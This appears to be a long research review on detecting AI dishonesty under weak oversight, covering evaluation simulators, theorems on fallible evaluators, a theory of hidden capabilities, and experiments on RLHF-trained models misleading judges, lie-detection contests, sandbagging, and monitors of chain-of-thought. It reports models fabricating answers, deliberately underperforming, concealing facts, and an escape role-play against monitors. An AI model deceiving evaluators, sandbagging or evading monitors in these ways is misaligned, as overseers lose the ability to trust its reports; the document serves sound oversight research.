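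Another winning idea was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The Alignment Research Center links this to the common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest while it is weak will stay honest, because each improvement requires only a small update. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new method of making predictions alongside its old one. Extending the honest reporter's dictionary to cover the new method could take more work than adding an evaluation simulator for that part alone. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor stored them, and a spot check could easily miss the difference.

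Some entrants suggested training on the judgements of better and better evaluators and then asking for the judgement of a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies this idea to language models by telling the model during training how good the oversight is, then asking for an ideal evaluator's answer once the model is in use. The Alignment Research Center's objection to the earlier proposals applies here too. The simplest way to predict a series of evaluators may be to model the process that produced their labels, which never included a perfect evaluator. When asked for a perfect evaluator's judgement, the system might answer as a somewhat better evaluator would, or behave unpredictably.

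### When the system's concepts are not ours

All of these remedies depend on the predictor's knowledge including something that corresponds to "the diamond". Christiano and colleagues consider what would happen if people could adopt the predictor's whole network as their own. They might find that it has no variable for diamonds or robbers, and then they could not use it to label anything except the video. This mismatch of concepts can make a knowledge gap very hard to close. The predictor might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, but Christiano and colleagues worry more about mismatches that nobody could describe so neatly. They point out that researchers can recognise some of the computations inside a large language model but cannot recognise many others.

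Honesty can still have a clear meaning when an AI and its questioners use different concepts. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party, and people who believe that "miasma" causes flu ask an AI that knows about viruses whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say yes if the guests had caught flu, because something real lies behind the pattern that these people call miasma. If somebody had poisoned the guests, the AI should say no, even though the illness looks the same. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and restrict their problem to plain questions whose answers would be obvious to anyone who knew the facts.

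Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain their observations with different hidden variables. They prove conditions that guarantee that one agent's variables are functions of the other's, and show that no more general conditions would guarantee this without further assumptions. The guarantee holds approximately when the conditions do. Where the guarantee applies, an honest reporter is possible, but so is the evaluation simulator, and training still has to produce the honest reporter.

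### Honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to turn part of this argument into theorems. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for a system's decisions and diamonds for its reward. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the system sees that fact before deciding, and an arrow into the reward means the reward depends on the fact or decision where the arrow starts.

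In their first example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. All three measurements have arrows into the system's decision, so the system can observe them. Sunshine affects the measurements, so it has arrows into them, but it has none into the decision and is therefore latent for the system, which can still infer it. Sunshine is also latent for the developers, so the diagram has no arrow from it to the reward. The developers can reward a correct answer about temperature by checking the report, but they have no direct way to do the same for sunshine.

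An answer's truthfulness depends on a diagram of how the world really works, while its honesty depends on the system's own version of that diagram. Developers can't see the system's version, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can try to reward truth instead. Suppose a football league pays a referee for every call that an infallible video review confirms. The referee earns the most by always making the call he thinks is most likely to be right, which is the honest call, even though some of his calls will be wrong.

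Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honest answers are always truthful. The first is that the observations settle the question, meaning that anyone with a correct model of the world would give the right answer a probability of 1. The second is that the system is capable enough. Two of the paper's authors, Richens and Everitt, had already shown that a system that chooses well under every possible change to its environment must have a nearly correct causal model of it. If the reward that the system misses compared with the best possible choices is always below δ, then its probability for the right answer is at least

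1 − Cδ,

where C is a constant that depends on the environment. Once δ is below 1/(2C), the right answer has a probability of more than one half, so it must be the system's best guess.

The first condition is so demanding that a referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time doesn't meet it. Code seems a better fit, since a program's text determines whether it is safe. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that a system makes perfect use of what it knows, and a real system may not have enough computation to work out the answer from the text.

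### Training with a fallible evaluator

Latent facts can rarely be checked directly, so the next two theorems add the evaluator to the diagram. The system now receives a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise.

Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake learnable if the system's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, and the system is shown a program that contains it. The system is 95% sure that the program is unsafe and 90% sure that the engineer will call it safe. Its average reward is 0.9 for saying "safe" and 0.1 for saying "unsafe". By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every system that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.

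Random mistakes do much less damage than learnable ones. If the engineer mislabelled 5% of programs at random, the system could not predict which ones, so its best guess about the label would still be its best guess about the program. Asking the system for probabilities instead of a single answer would not help with learnable mistakes, because rules that reward honest probabilities have to score them against what really happened, and here only the engineer's verdict is available.

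Theorem 5.1 applies to systems that earn the maximum possible reward, which real training usually doesn't achieve. Christiano and colleagues expect training to tolerate a small number of errors. They suggest that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should do little harm. They would also penalise an answer only when the evaluator is confident that another answer is better. The theorem should therefore concern developers more if their evaluators have systematic blind spots than if they make occasional mistakes.

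Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose the engineer correctly labels 1,000 training programs. The developers then use the system on 100 harder programs, 30 of which would fool the engineer. Assume that the honest reporter always answers correctly and that the evaluation simulator always predicts the engineer's label.

| | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
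|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on 1,000 training programs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers on 100 harder programs | 100 | 70 |
| Answers on the harder programs that the engineer would mark correct | 70 | 100 |

An honest reporter and an evaluation simulator would both get a perfect training score, so the score is not evidence for one over the other. If the developers had thought beforehand that an honest reporter was nine times as likely, they should still think so after seeing the score. The engineer's marks on the harder programs would mislead them. If they added those marks to the training data, the honest reporter would score 1,070 out of 1,100 and the evaluation simulator would score 1,100, which is the situation in Theorem 5.1.

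In their proof, Friedl and colleagues define two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator, and show that both lead to the same behaviour throughout training but to different behaviour on at least one question outside it. A training method that does not favour one equally capable system over another may therefore produce a system with either goal. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about behavioural tests of AI in general. A limited set of tests can expose failures, but the results may fit several hypotheses about what the system is really like, especially if it can tell when people are evaluating it.

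Independent ground truth would quickly distinguish the two reporters. If someone could establish the right answers for ten of the harder programs, picked at random, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one of them fools the engineer, and the evaluation simulator would get that one wrong. But a system could also learn to simulate whoever established those answers, and it would then get programs wrong when they fool that person as well.

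### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the assumption that the training method is "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. They prove that an evaluation simulator is among the systems that do perfectly in training, but the conclusion that the method might produce it follows from the definition. In the abstract, they omit this condition and rule out any method that uses only feedback on behaviour and is certain to produce an honest system. That claim is too strong. A method could use only such feedback and still reliably produce honest reporters because of how the network is built or how training adjusts it.

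The theorem also does not make dishonesty likely. A method could produce an honest reporter in 99 of every 100 runs, and developers would still have no guarantee if they could not rule out the other run. The odds depend on which solutions training tends to find, so they are not even just because there are two kinds of reporter. Researchers can estimate the odds by training systems on checkable questions and testing them on harder ones whose answers the researchers already know.

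The theorem would not apply to a developer who knew of a bias towards honest reporters, but such a bias might not last. In Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples, honesty is the simpler solution as long as translating between the system's concepts and ours is simple. If that translation becomes more complex as systems improve, experiments on weaker systems could make us too optimistic about stronger ones.

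Developers could also reward honest answers directly if they could observe what a system believes. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to observe these beliefs, and probes are a simple attempt at this. Christiano and colleagues say that reading a belief would be fairly easy if a single artificial neuron recorded whether the diamond was in the room. In harder cases, the belief is a complicated function of the whole network, and researchers have to choose between many ways of reading it. If the method they choose is complicated enough, it can produce the structure they hoped to find even when the network doesn't contain it.

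The theorems also leave out some cases that matter in practice. They cover only questions about the value of a single variable and do not address mismatched concepts. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 assume that an answer has no effect on the world apart from the reward. This assumption fails if an engineer releases code because the system calls it safe. A system with a stake in the release would then have a reason to lie that the diagram does not include.

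### What tests can show about a more capable system

Developers also test systems after training, and a system that knows more than they do might hide it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, offers a theory of such tests that starts from what the evaluator can tell apart. An agent draws a distinction between two inputs if it perceives them differently. Inputs that it can't tell apart form a cell, and its cells together form a partition of all the possible inputs. In symbols, inputs s and s′ are in the same cell for agent A when

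P_A(s) = P_A(s′),

where P_A(s) is what A perceives when given s. The theory has one axiom, that whatever an agent does in response to an input depends only on what it perceives. An evaluator must therefore treat any two inputs in the same cell alike.

If the engineer can't tell a safe program from one with a subtle flaw, any standard the engineer applies must accept the same answers for both. An honest system that calls one safe and the other unsafe will therefore be marked wrong on one of them, while an evaluation simulator will be marked right on both. Mahran suggests reading the ELK problem as a failure of this kind, caused by the overseer's limits.

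One system is at least as sharp as another if it draws every distinction that the other draws. Mahran proves that a system at least as sharp as its evaluator can always act as if it were no sharper, by ignoring the extra distinctions. Mahran also proves that a system that misses one of the evaluator's distinctions can't make up for it, because it has to respond the same way to two inputs that need different responses.

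Mahran's worked example has 20 inputs. Each is a solution to a problem, with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer, so the inputs fall into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution that the judge can't tell apart. In the echo test, the judge sends a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer.

A system that reads both the reasoning and the final answer could pass all 20 times by replying to everything with a valid solution that has the same final answer. A system that reads only the final answer could pass with exactly the same replies, so the judge can't tell which of the two can spot flawed reasoning. A third system, which misreads 8 as 3, gives the same reply to both and must fail on at least one. Mahran shows that no other test this judge could grade would reveal more about which distinctions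 a system draws. Passing shows that a system draws every distinction the judge does, but not whether it draws any others.

A better judge helps only if the system cooperates. If a second judge checks the reasoning, the first system can show that it reads the reasoning. But it can also hide this by continuing to send valid solutions and failing on the ten flawed ones, just as a system that never read the reasoning would. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish a perfect imitation of a weaker system from the weaker system itself.

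The same limitation applies to a system's claims about its own abilities. A suitable test will expose a system that falsely claims it can tell two programs apart, but no behavioural test can refute a false claim that it can't, because the system can act exactly like one that really can't. So if a system falsely says it can't tell whether some code is safe, an engineer can't show from its behaviour alone that it is lying. Treating failure as a sign of concealment would make things worse. In Mahran's idealised case, a detector that does this flags every honestly weak system and misses every stronger system that passes itself off as the evaluator's equal.

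Concealment is harder when the evaluator has information that the system doesn't control. If the agent reviewing the code claims that every test passed, the engineer can find the failed test in a log that the agent can't edit. Mahran proves that when an evaluator checks several channels against each other, a system that controls one of them, such as its chain of thought, but can't affect the others can use that channel to hide only what all the others miss. The log, for example, would not reveal a flaw that no test reached. A probe can count as another channel, but only to the extent that the system can't shape the activity the probe reads. A probe can show that a system draws a distinction, but finding nothing proves little unless the probe captures everything in the part of the network it reads.

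### Predictions and idealisations

Mahran makes three predictions that experiments could test. The first is that giving a system better prompts or more computation will not make its concealment easier to detect, while giving the evaluator more resources can. The prediction has a large exception, because it doesn't cover cases where the extra help breaks the concealment. In several experiments, prompting or further training recovered abilities that researchers had hidden in models. Mahran places these results under the exception, so they don't count against the prediction.

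The second prediction concerns random noise added to a model's weights. In 2025, Tice and colleagues found that noise could improve the scores of models that were underperforming on purpose. Among models instructed to underperform, scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Mahran's explanation is that the concealment relies on a small part of the network and so breaks before the underlying ability does. If that is right, a model with added noise should give the same answers it would have given without concealment, and scores should improve less on tasks that need more layers of processing. Tice and colleagues did not test either claim.

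The third prediction is that if training shapes a model's hidden messages to escape a monitor across many different inputs, the encoding should end up leaving the monitor's score for each individual output unchanged. A second monitor that distinguishes between outputs differently might still detect the messages.

The mathematics treats perception as exact, so two inputs are either identical or different to an agent, but real models distinguish inputs by degrees and often answer at random. Mahran addresses part of this randomness by showing that a system that can't tell two inputs apart has at most a 1/4 chance of passing the echo test on both by guessing, or at most 1 in 1,024 if the evaluator tries each input five times.

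Exhaustive testing is a bigger assumption. To be sure of catching a weakness, the evaluator has to try both members of a pair that the system confuses. If there is only one such pair and the evaluator tries a random tenth of all inputs, the chance of trying both is about 1%.

The result about weaker systems also has little bearing on language models. Any system that can copy its input draws every possible distinction in Mahran's sense, even if it understands none of them. It would pass the echo test by repeating what it received, whether or not it could find a bug. Mahran accepts this and separates drawing a distinction from being able to use it.

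The result about stronger systems also has a gap, because it proves that a perfect imitation of a weaker system exists but not that a particular model can work it out. The model would need to know how the weaker system behaves and how the evaluator sees it. Mahran cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which models tried to underperform without being noticed by a monitor that read both their reasoning and their answers. The monitor approved 2% to 6% of the attempts that lowered the score when the models did not know about it, and 16% to 36% when they did, so it still caught most of these attempts.

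## Experiments with a single judge weaker than the system it checks

If the theorems about fallible evaluators apply in practice, a system trained on an evaluator's verdicts should learn to exploit that evaluator's predictable mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested for this effect with human evaluators. Most later experiments have used small AI models to judge larger ones.

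### People with a few minutes to decide

Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

Researchers trained two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for difficult problems. The researchers could check the output of both models. Several people with no time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average.

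Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers by checking them against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF.

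After RLHF, the judges approved more answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. The table shows how often judges accepted a wrong answer and how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
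| Reading, from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, from two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The programming task shows most clearly how this happened. In a pilot, people checking a program wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Its programs were also harder to read, which made judges rely more on testing. The student judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. In the reading task, the trained model invented evidence, including statistics, that readers found convincing.

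Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the reading experiment and found serious problems in its code. During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the options and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

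Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at around 50%. They attribute the original result to the missing text. However, when they went back to the shortened stories and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompt must have mattered too.

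According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's group considers the missing text part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. The original paper doesn't mention the missing text. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming result is more reliable, although the experiment's code also cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read.

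Because the reading model was missing some of the text, it usually couldn't know the right answer during training, so it learned to argue well for guesses. The judges had the whole passage and lacked only the time to read it properly. The reading experiment is therefore better evidence about persuasive mistakes than about lies.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe. Similar probes had detected flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993 in a model trained to write them in response to a trigger. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. But nobody had established that this model knew its answers were wrong, and if it didn't, the probe had no lies to detect.

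### A small model judging larger ones

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* was a lie-detection competition held in July 2026, with datasets from nine independent teams. EleutherAI, which took part, calls the models under test "suspects". The suspects had between 27 and 120 billion parameters, while the trusted judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B, had 9 billion. Competitors could question a suspect and use the judge. In a separate white-box track, they could also read the suspect's internal activity. Detectors had no internet access, so the suspect and the judge were their only sources of knowledge.

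EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month with a two-phase method. In the first phase, the judge answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims, with the tone and hedging removed. In the second phase, it decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. Its instructions are to use its own knowledge and to call a reply deceptive if even one confident claim is false. It decides twice, with the options in opposite orders, in case it favours whichever comes first.

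For the white-box track, EleutherAI also showed the suspect its own conversation as if a third party were auditing it. They asked it whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and measured how strongly it favoured answering "no".

The table gives AUROCs on Iris and Notus, the two datasets used for the public rankings, averaged over three families of suspects.

| Method | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
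| Organisers' simple judge model | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Organisers' best probe | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 |

The simple judge had almost solved Iris before the competition started, but its performance on Notus was close to chance. EleutherAI's black-box method did well on both, and access to the suspect's internals added only about 0.02 to the score. On the last day, the team SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI with scores of roughly 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track.

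These scores may overstate the detectors' performance, because teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes and adjust it to the same two datasets. The final ranking depends on hidden datasets instead. Al Zami and colleagues, who tested their own detector on the hidden data, warn that the official white-box results for the Qwen suspects may be faulty. The software may not have loaded the extra weights that distinguished these suspects from the ordinary model.

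### Sixty lies and sixty honest replies in the same words

The judge could catch models up to 13 times its size partly because many of the lies were about things it knew. In the practice data, one suspect said that Fiji was a brand of bottled water and not a country, and another said that Somalia was a type of pasta. To find out how much a judge relies on its own knowledge, EleutherAI built a dataset in which the suspect's replies contained no clues about whether it was lying.

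Gemma 3 27B answered several hundred trivia questions, five times each. The experiment used 60 questions that it answered correctly every time and 60 that it got wrong every time, all paired with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." This reply was a lie when Gemma could answer the question and honest when it couldn't, so nobody could tell which replies were lies from the reply alone.

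Three judge models from different families still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. EleutherAI then removed the reply and asked Qwen 3.5 9B whether it knew the answer to each question, which predicted the labels about as well as the judges had. Whether Qwen could actually answer the question was an even better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When EleutherAI compared only questions with the same result for Qwen, the remaining difference between lies and honest replies could have been due to chance.

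They also checked other explanations. A detector that used only the wording of the questions made predictions in the wrong direction. The judge performed at chance when a model denied knowing something about itself, because there was then no outside fact for the judge to know.

The judge apparently used its own knowledge to estimate what the suspect knew. This works because language models learn from much of the same text. On EleutherAI's trivia questions, when one model couldn't answer a question, the other also failed about 96% of the time, compared with a normal failure rate of about 23%.

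The stand-in fails when the suspect knows more than the judge, and a rough calculation suggests how often that happened here. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. Suppose that Qwen failed 96% of the questions that Gemma failed, and so correctly judged 96% of the honest replies to be honest. An AUROC of 0.82 then means that it caught 68% of the lies, since (0.96 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.82. It would have missed the other 32%, or about 19 lies, all about facts that Gemma knew and Qwen did not, and it would miss more if the knowledge gap were wider.

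A judge that relies on its own knowledge can also mistake honesty for deception. EleutherAI's method treats the judge's answer as ground truth, so a true reply may look like a lie if the judge is wrong. If the judge missed the flaw in the engineer's code, an evaluation simulator would again do better than an honest suspect.

EleutherAI thinks judges may also notice how a suspect speaks. Models sometimes seemed to hedge for longer before asserting something false than before denying something true, though the evidence is anecdotal. Qwen 3.5 27B judged its own conversations well when EleutherAI presented them as another model's. The same approach did not work for Gemma or Nemotron, even though a model that judges itself has no knowledge gap to overcome.

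A probe doesn't need a judge that knows the answer, but it can score lies lower than honest answers. EleutherAI ran five probes on a wide range of deception datasets, and each did very well on some but significantly worse than chance on at least one. One of the organisers' probes had a similar problem on Iris, where its AUROC was 0.854 for Qwen and 0.338 for Gemma. With labelled examples, an evaluator could notice the reversal and flip the scores. On questions that nobody can check, the evaluator couldn't tell that the scores were reversed.

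### What happens as the checked system gets stronger

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of judge and agent among four Qwen-2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each agent had to read a file and write something based on it. In half of the runs, the agent's tools were broken, returning an error or an irrelevant file. Zhou and colleagues counted the agent as deceptive if it gave a substantial answer anyway without mentioning the problem. In one run, an agent failed to open a briefing on media ethics but still wrote a memo about the dilemmas the briefing supposedly described.

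The judges read the agent's answer and a log of its actions. Judges that gave a direct verdict were right about 7B agents 78–85% of the time, but about 72B agents only 62–71%. FormalJudge instead asks the same models up to 15 narrow questions about the log, such as whether a tool failed, and a program that checks logical statements combines the answers. One of its rules is that an agent was deceptive if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantial answer without disclosing any problem. This method was right 91–96% of the time, and even the 7B judge scored over 90% on the 72B agents.

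The comparison favours FormalJudge, because its rules are very close to the definition of deception that Zhou and colleagues used to create the examples. The ordinary judges had to work out what counted as deception, sometimes with the help of a few examples. A few lines of code in any language could apply the rule about failed tools. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking the right questions rather than from formal proof.

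The ordinary judges' decline may not be due to their weakness either. Zhou and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than any of the Qwen agents, as a judge on these tasks. Its accuracy fell too, from 71% on the 7B agent to 63% on the 72B agent. They suggest that larger agents write more convincing fabrications, which could fool strong judges as well as weak ones.

The log usually contained evidence that the tool had failed, but the judge gave more weight to a fluent answer. Narrow questions help with this, though they would help much less if an AI system told an engineer that code was safe while believing otherwise, because the log may contain no tool failure to ask about.

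Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how fast oversight gets harder as the ability gap between the overseer and the system widens. They had models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard". In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, so it belongs with experiments comparing several systems.

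Engels and colleagues rated each model in each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of games. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game rises linearly with general ability, between a floor where a model can't play and a ceiling where it can't improve.

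General ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but helped the Houdini more in Backdoor Code. Stronger Houdinis won more often in Backdoor Code because more of their hidden faults worked. They were no better at hiding them, since a Guard was just as likely to spot a working fault from a strong model as from a weak one. The faults were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people.

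From these lines, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is little better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. These estimates assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so two checks that each succeed 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time.

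I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

The 14 models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were 400 points apart, and the estimates extend the lines well beyond the data. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that Chatbot Arena ratings may partly reflect what people like in an answer rather than how capable the model is.

### Why size is a poor measure of the knowledge gap

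A system can know more than its evaluator without being larger. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had one model sell a used car to another. Both knew the mileage, the market value and the asking price of $12,600. Only the seller knew that the transmission was failing and might need a $6,000 replacement within six months, and the researchers instructed it to hide this. In some runs, the buyer and seller were the same 235-billion-parameter model, so the seller knew more only because the researchers had told it more.

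A monitor with 2 billion parameters read the seller's chain of thought and its messages, and warned the buyer when the two seemed to conflict. It gave 83 to 179 warnings per 100 negotiations, depending on the models. Coffey and colleagues checked 60 warnings by hand and judged 50 of them correct. When a 27-billion-parameter buyer faced the 235-billion-parameter seller, the warnings raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from about 8% to 41%.

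The monitor could catch a seller more than 100 times its size because the seller's reasoning contained the facts it was hiding, and the monitor only had to compare that reasoning with the seller's message. In one example, the seller wrote in its reasoning that a shudder in the car was "temporarily masked and not documented", but wrote in its message that the car ran perfectly.

The number of alerts can't show whether larger sellers were more honest. Against the same small buyer, a 2-billion-parameter seller set off 179 alerts and the 235-billion-parameter seller set off 108. But only 65% of the checked alerts about the small seller were correct, compared with 90% for the large one. At those rates, the small seller had about 116 real cases of deception and the large one about 97, a much smaller difference. The large seller may also have hidden some of its deception better, and Coffey and colleagues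 did not measure how much the monitor missed.

Alerting the buyer to a lie did not always help it. The smallest buyer still made a deal with the large seller in more than half of the monitored negotiations. Telling the seller about the monitor did not stop the concealment. With the 27-billion-parameter buyer, alerts rose from 103 to 109, although more negotiations ended without a deal.

A difference in size can also overstate the difference in knowledge between two models. A 120-billion-parameter model that denies Fiji is a country has no advantage over a 9-billion-parameter judge on that question. Larger judges tend to know more, which may be one reason Hopkins and colleagues found them generally better at detecting lies, though not at every step up in size. But a model's knowledge also depends on its training data and the documents it can read, and EleutherAI points out that further training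 can make a suspect lose a fact that the judge still knows.

It would be better to measure the gap between the judge and the suspect question by question, as EleutherAI did for trivia. Researchers could test the two separately, then report the judge's accuracy on the questions that only the suspect could answer. They would need an answer key to sort the questions, so this would only test judges on questions that somebody else can already answer.

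## Experiments that compare the answers of several systems

An evaluator who can't check one system's answer can ask another system the same question. If one says that the code is safe and the other says it isn't, an evaluator who doesn't understand the code still knows that one of them is wrong, but has to decide which to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this problem to Plato, where Socrates wonders whether an ordinary person could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In Goldman's version, a novice hears two experts contradict each other and doesn't know enough to say who is right.

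Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might still have. The table applies them to an engineer who compares AI systems trained on much of the same data.

| Evidence | Example with human experts | Use with AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other can't | Easy to obtain, but training can make wrong answers more convincing |
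| Agreement from other experts | Most specialists take one side | Cheap to collect, but the systems may share mistakes |
| Appraisals by those who can assess experts | Degrees and professional licences | Benchmark scores, which cover only questions with known answers |
| Interests and biases | One expert works for the company that sells the drug | Developers may know what training rewarded, but similar training gives similar biases |
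| Track record | Old predictions that anyone can now check | Good evidence of ability, weaker evidence of honesty on questions nobody can check |

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see who was right. An engineer could similarly record which programs each system predicted would fail, and later check which ones did. This would expose an incompetent system but not an evaluation simulator, which would have an excellent record on every question that its evaluator could later settle.

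Knowing the interests behind two sources helps someone judge between them only when those interests differ. Goldman cites a review of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows who funded a study can allow for this difference. Two AI systems that both learned to please human raters have the same reason to mislead, so neither is a neutral source that an engineer can use to correct for the other's bias.

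### When agreement is weak evidence

Goldman's main warning concerns the number of experts on each side. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. Suppose that expert X asserts a claim H and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement is extra evidence for H only if

P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false).

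In other words, Y must have some chance of noticing when X is wrong. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's formal argument about experts who depend on each other rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that Goldman's principle does not hold in general. The inequality is still a useful guide to what the engineer needs to find out.

Suppose a system calls 90% of safe programs safe but also 20% of unsafe ones, and half of all programs are safe. When it calls a program safe, it is right 82% of the time. If a second system with the same error rates makes its mistakes independently and also calls the program safe, the chance that the program is safe rises to 95%. If the second system instead repeats 80% of the first system's wrong "safe" answers, its agreement raises the chance only to 84%.

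AI systems make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

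In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about future events. The figure is high partly because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the same outcome appears in every model's error. Two forecasters who picked numbers between 0 and 1 at random would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the events happened. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared the particular wrong answers that models gave.

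The overlap that let EleutherAI's judge estimate what a suspect knew therefore makes a second opinion less useful. It also distorts how one model rates another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct, and more accurate models scored too low, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was mistaken.

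Agreement doesn't rule out dishonesty either. Two evaluation simulators trained on the verdicts of similar people would agree wherever those people make the same mistake.

### How debate is meant to work

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says that a person can decide which of several conflicting experts to believe by assessing either the issue itself or the experts' reliability. Goldman's five kinds of evidence are mostly for assessing the experts, since a novice is badly placed to assess the issue. Debate is meant to let the novice assess the issue by making the experts find a part of it that the novice can understand.

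Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and developers reward whichever system the judge believes. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Any argument for a false conclusion contains at least one false step, and the opponent has to find only one. If the debaters split each disputed step into ten smaller ones, they can narrow a million-step argument to a single step in six rounds. The judge then has to check only that step.

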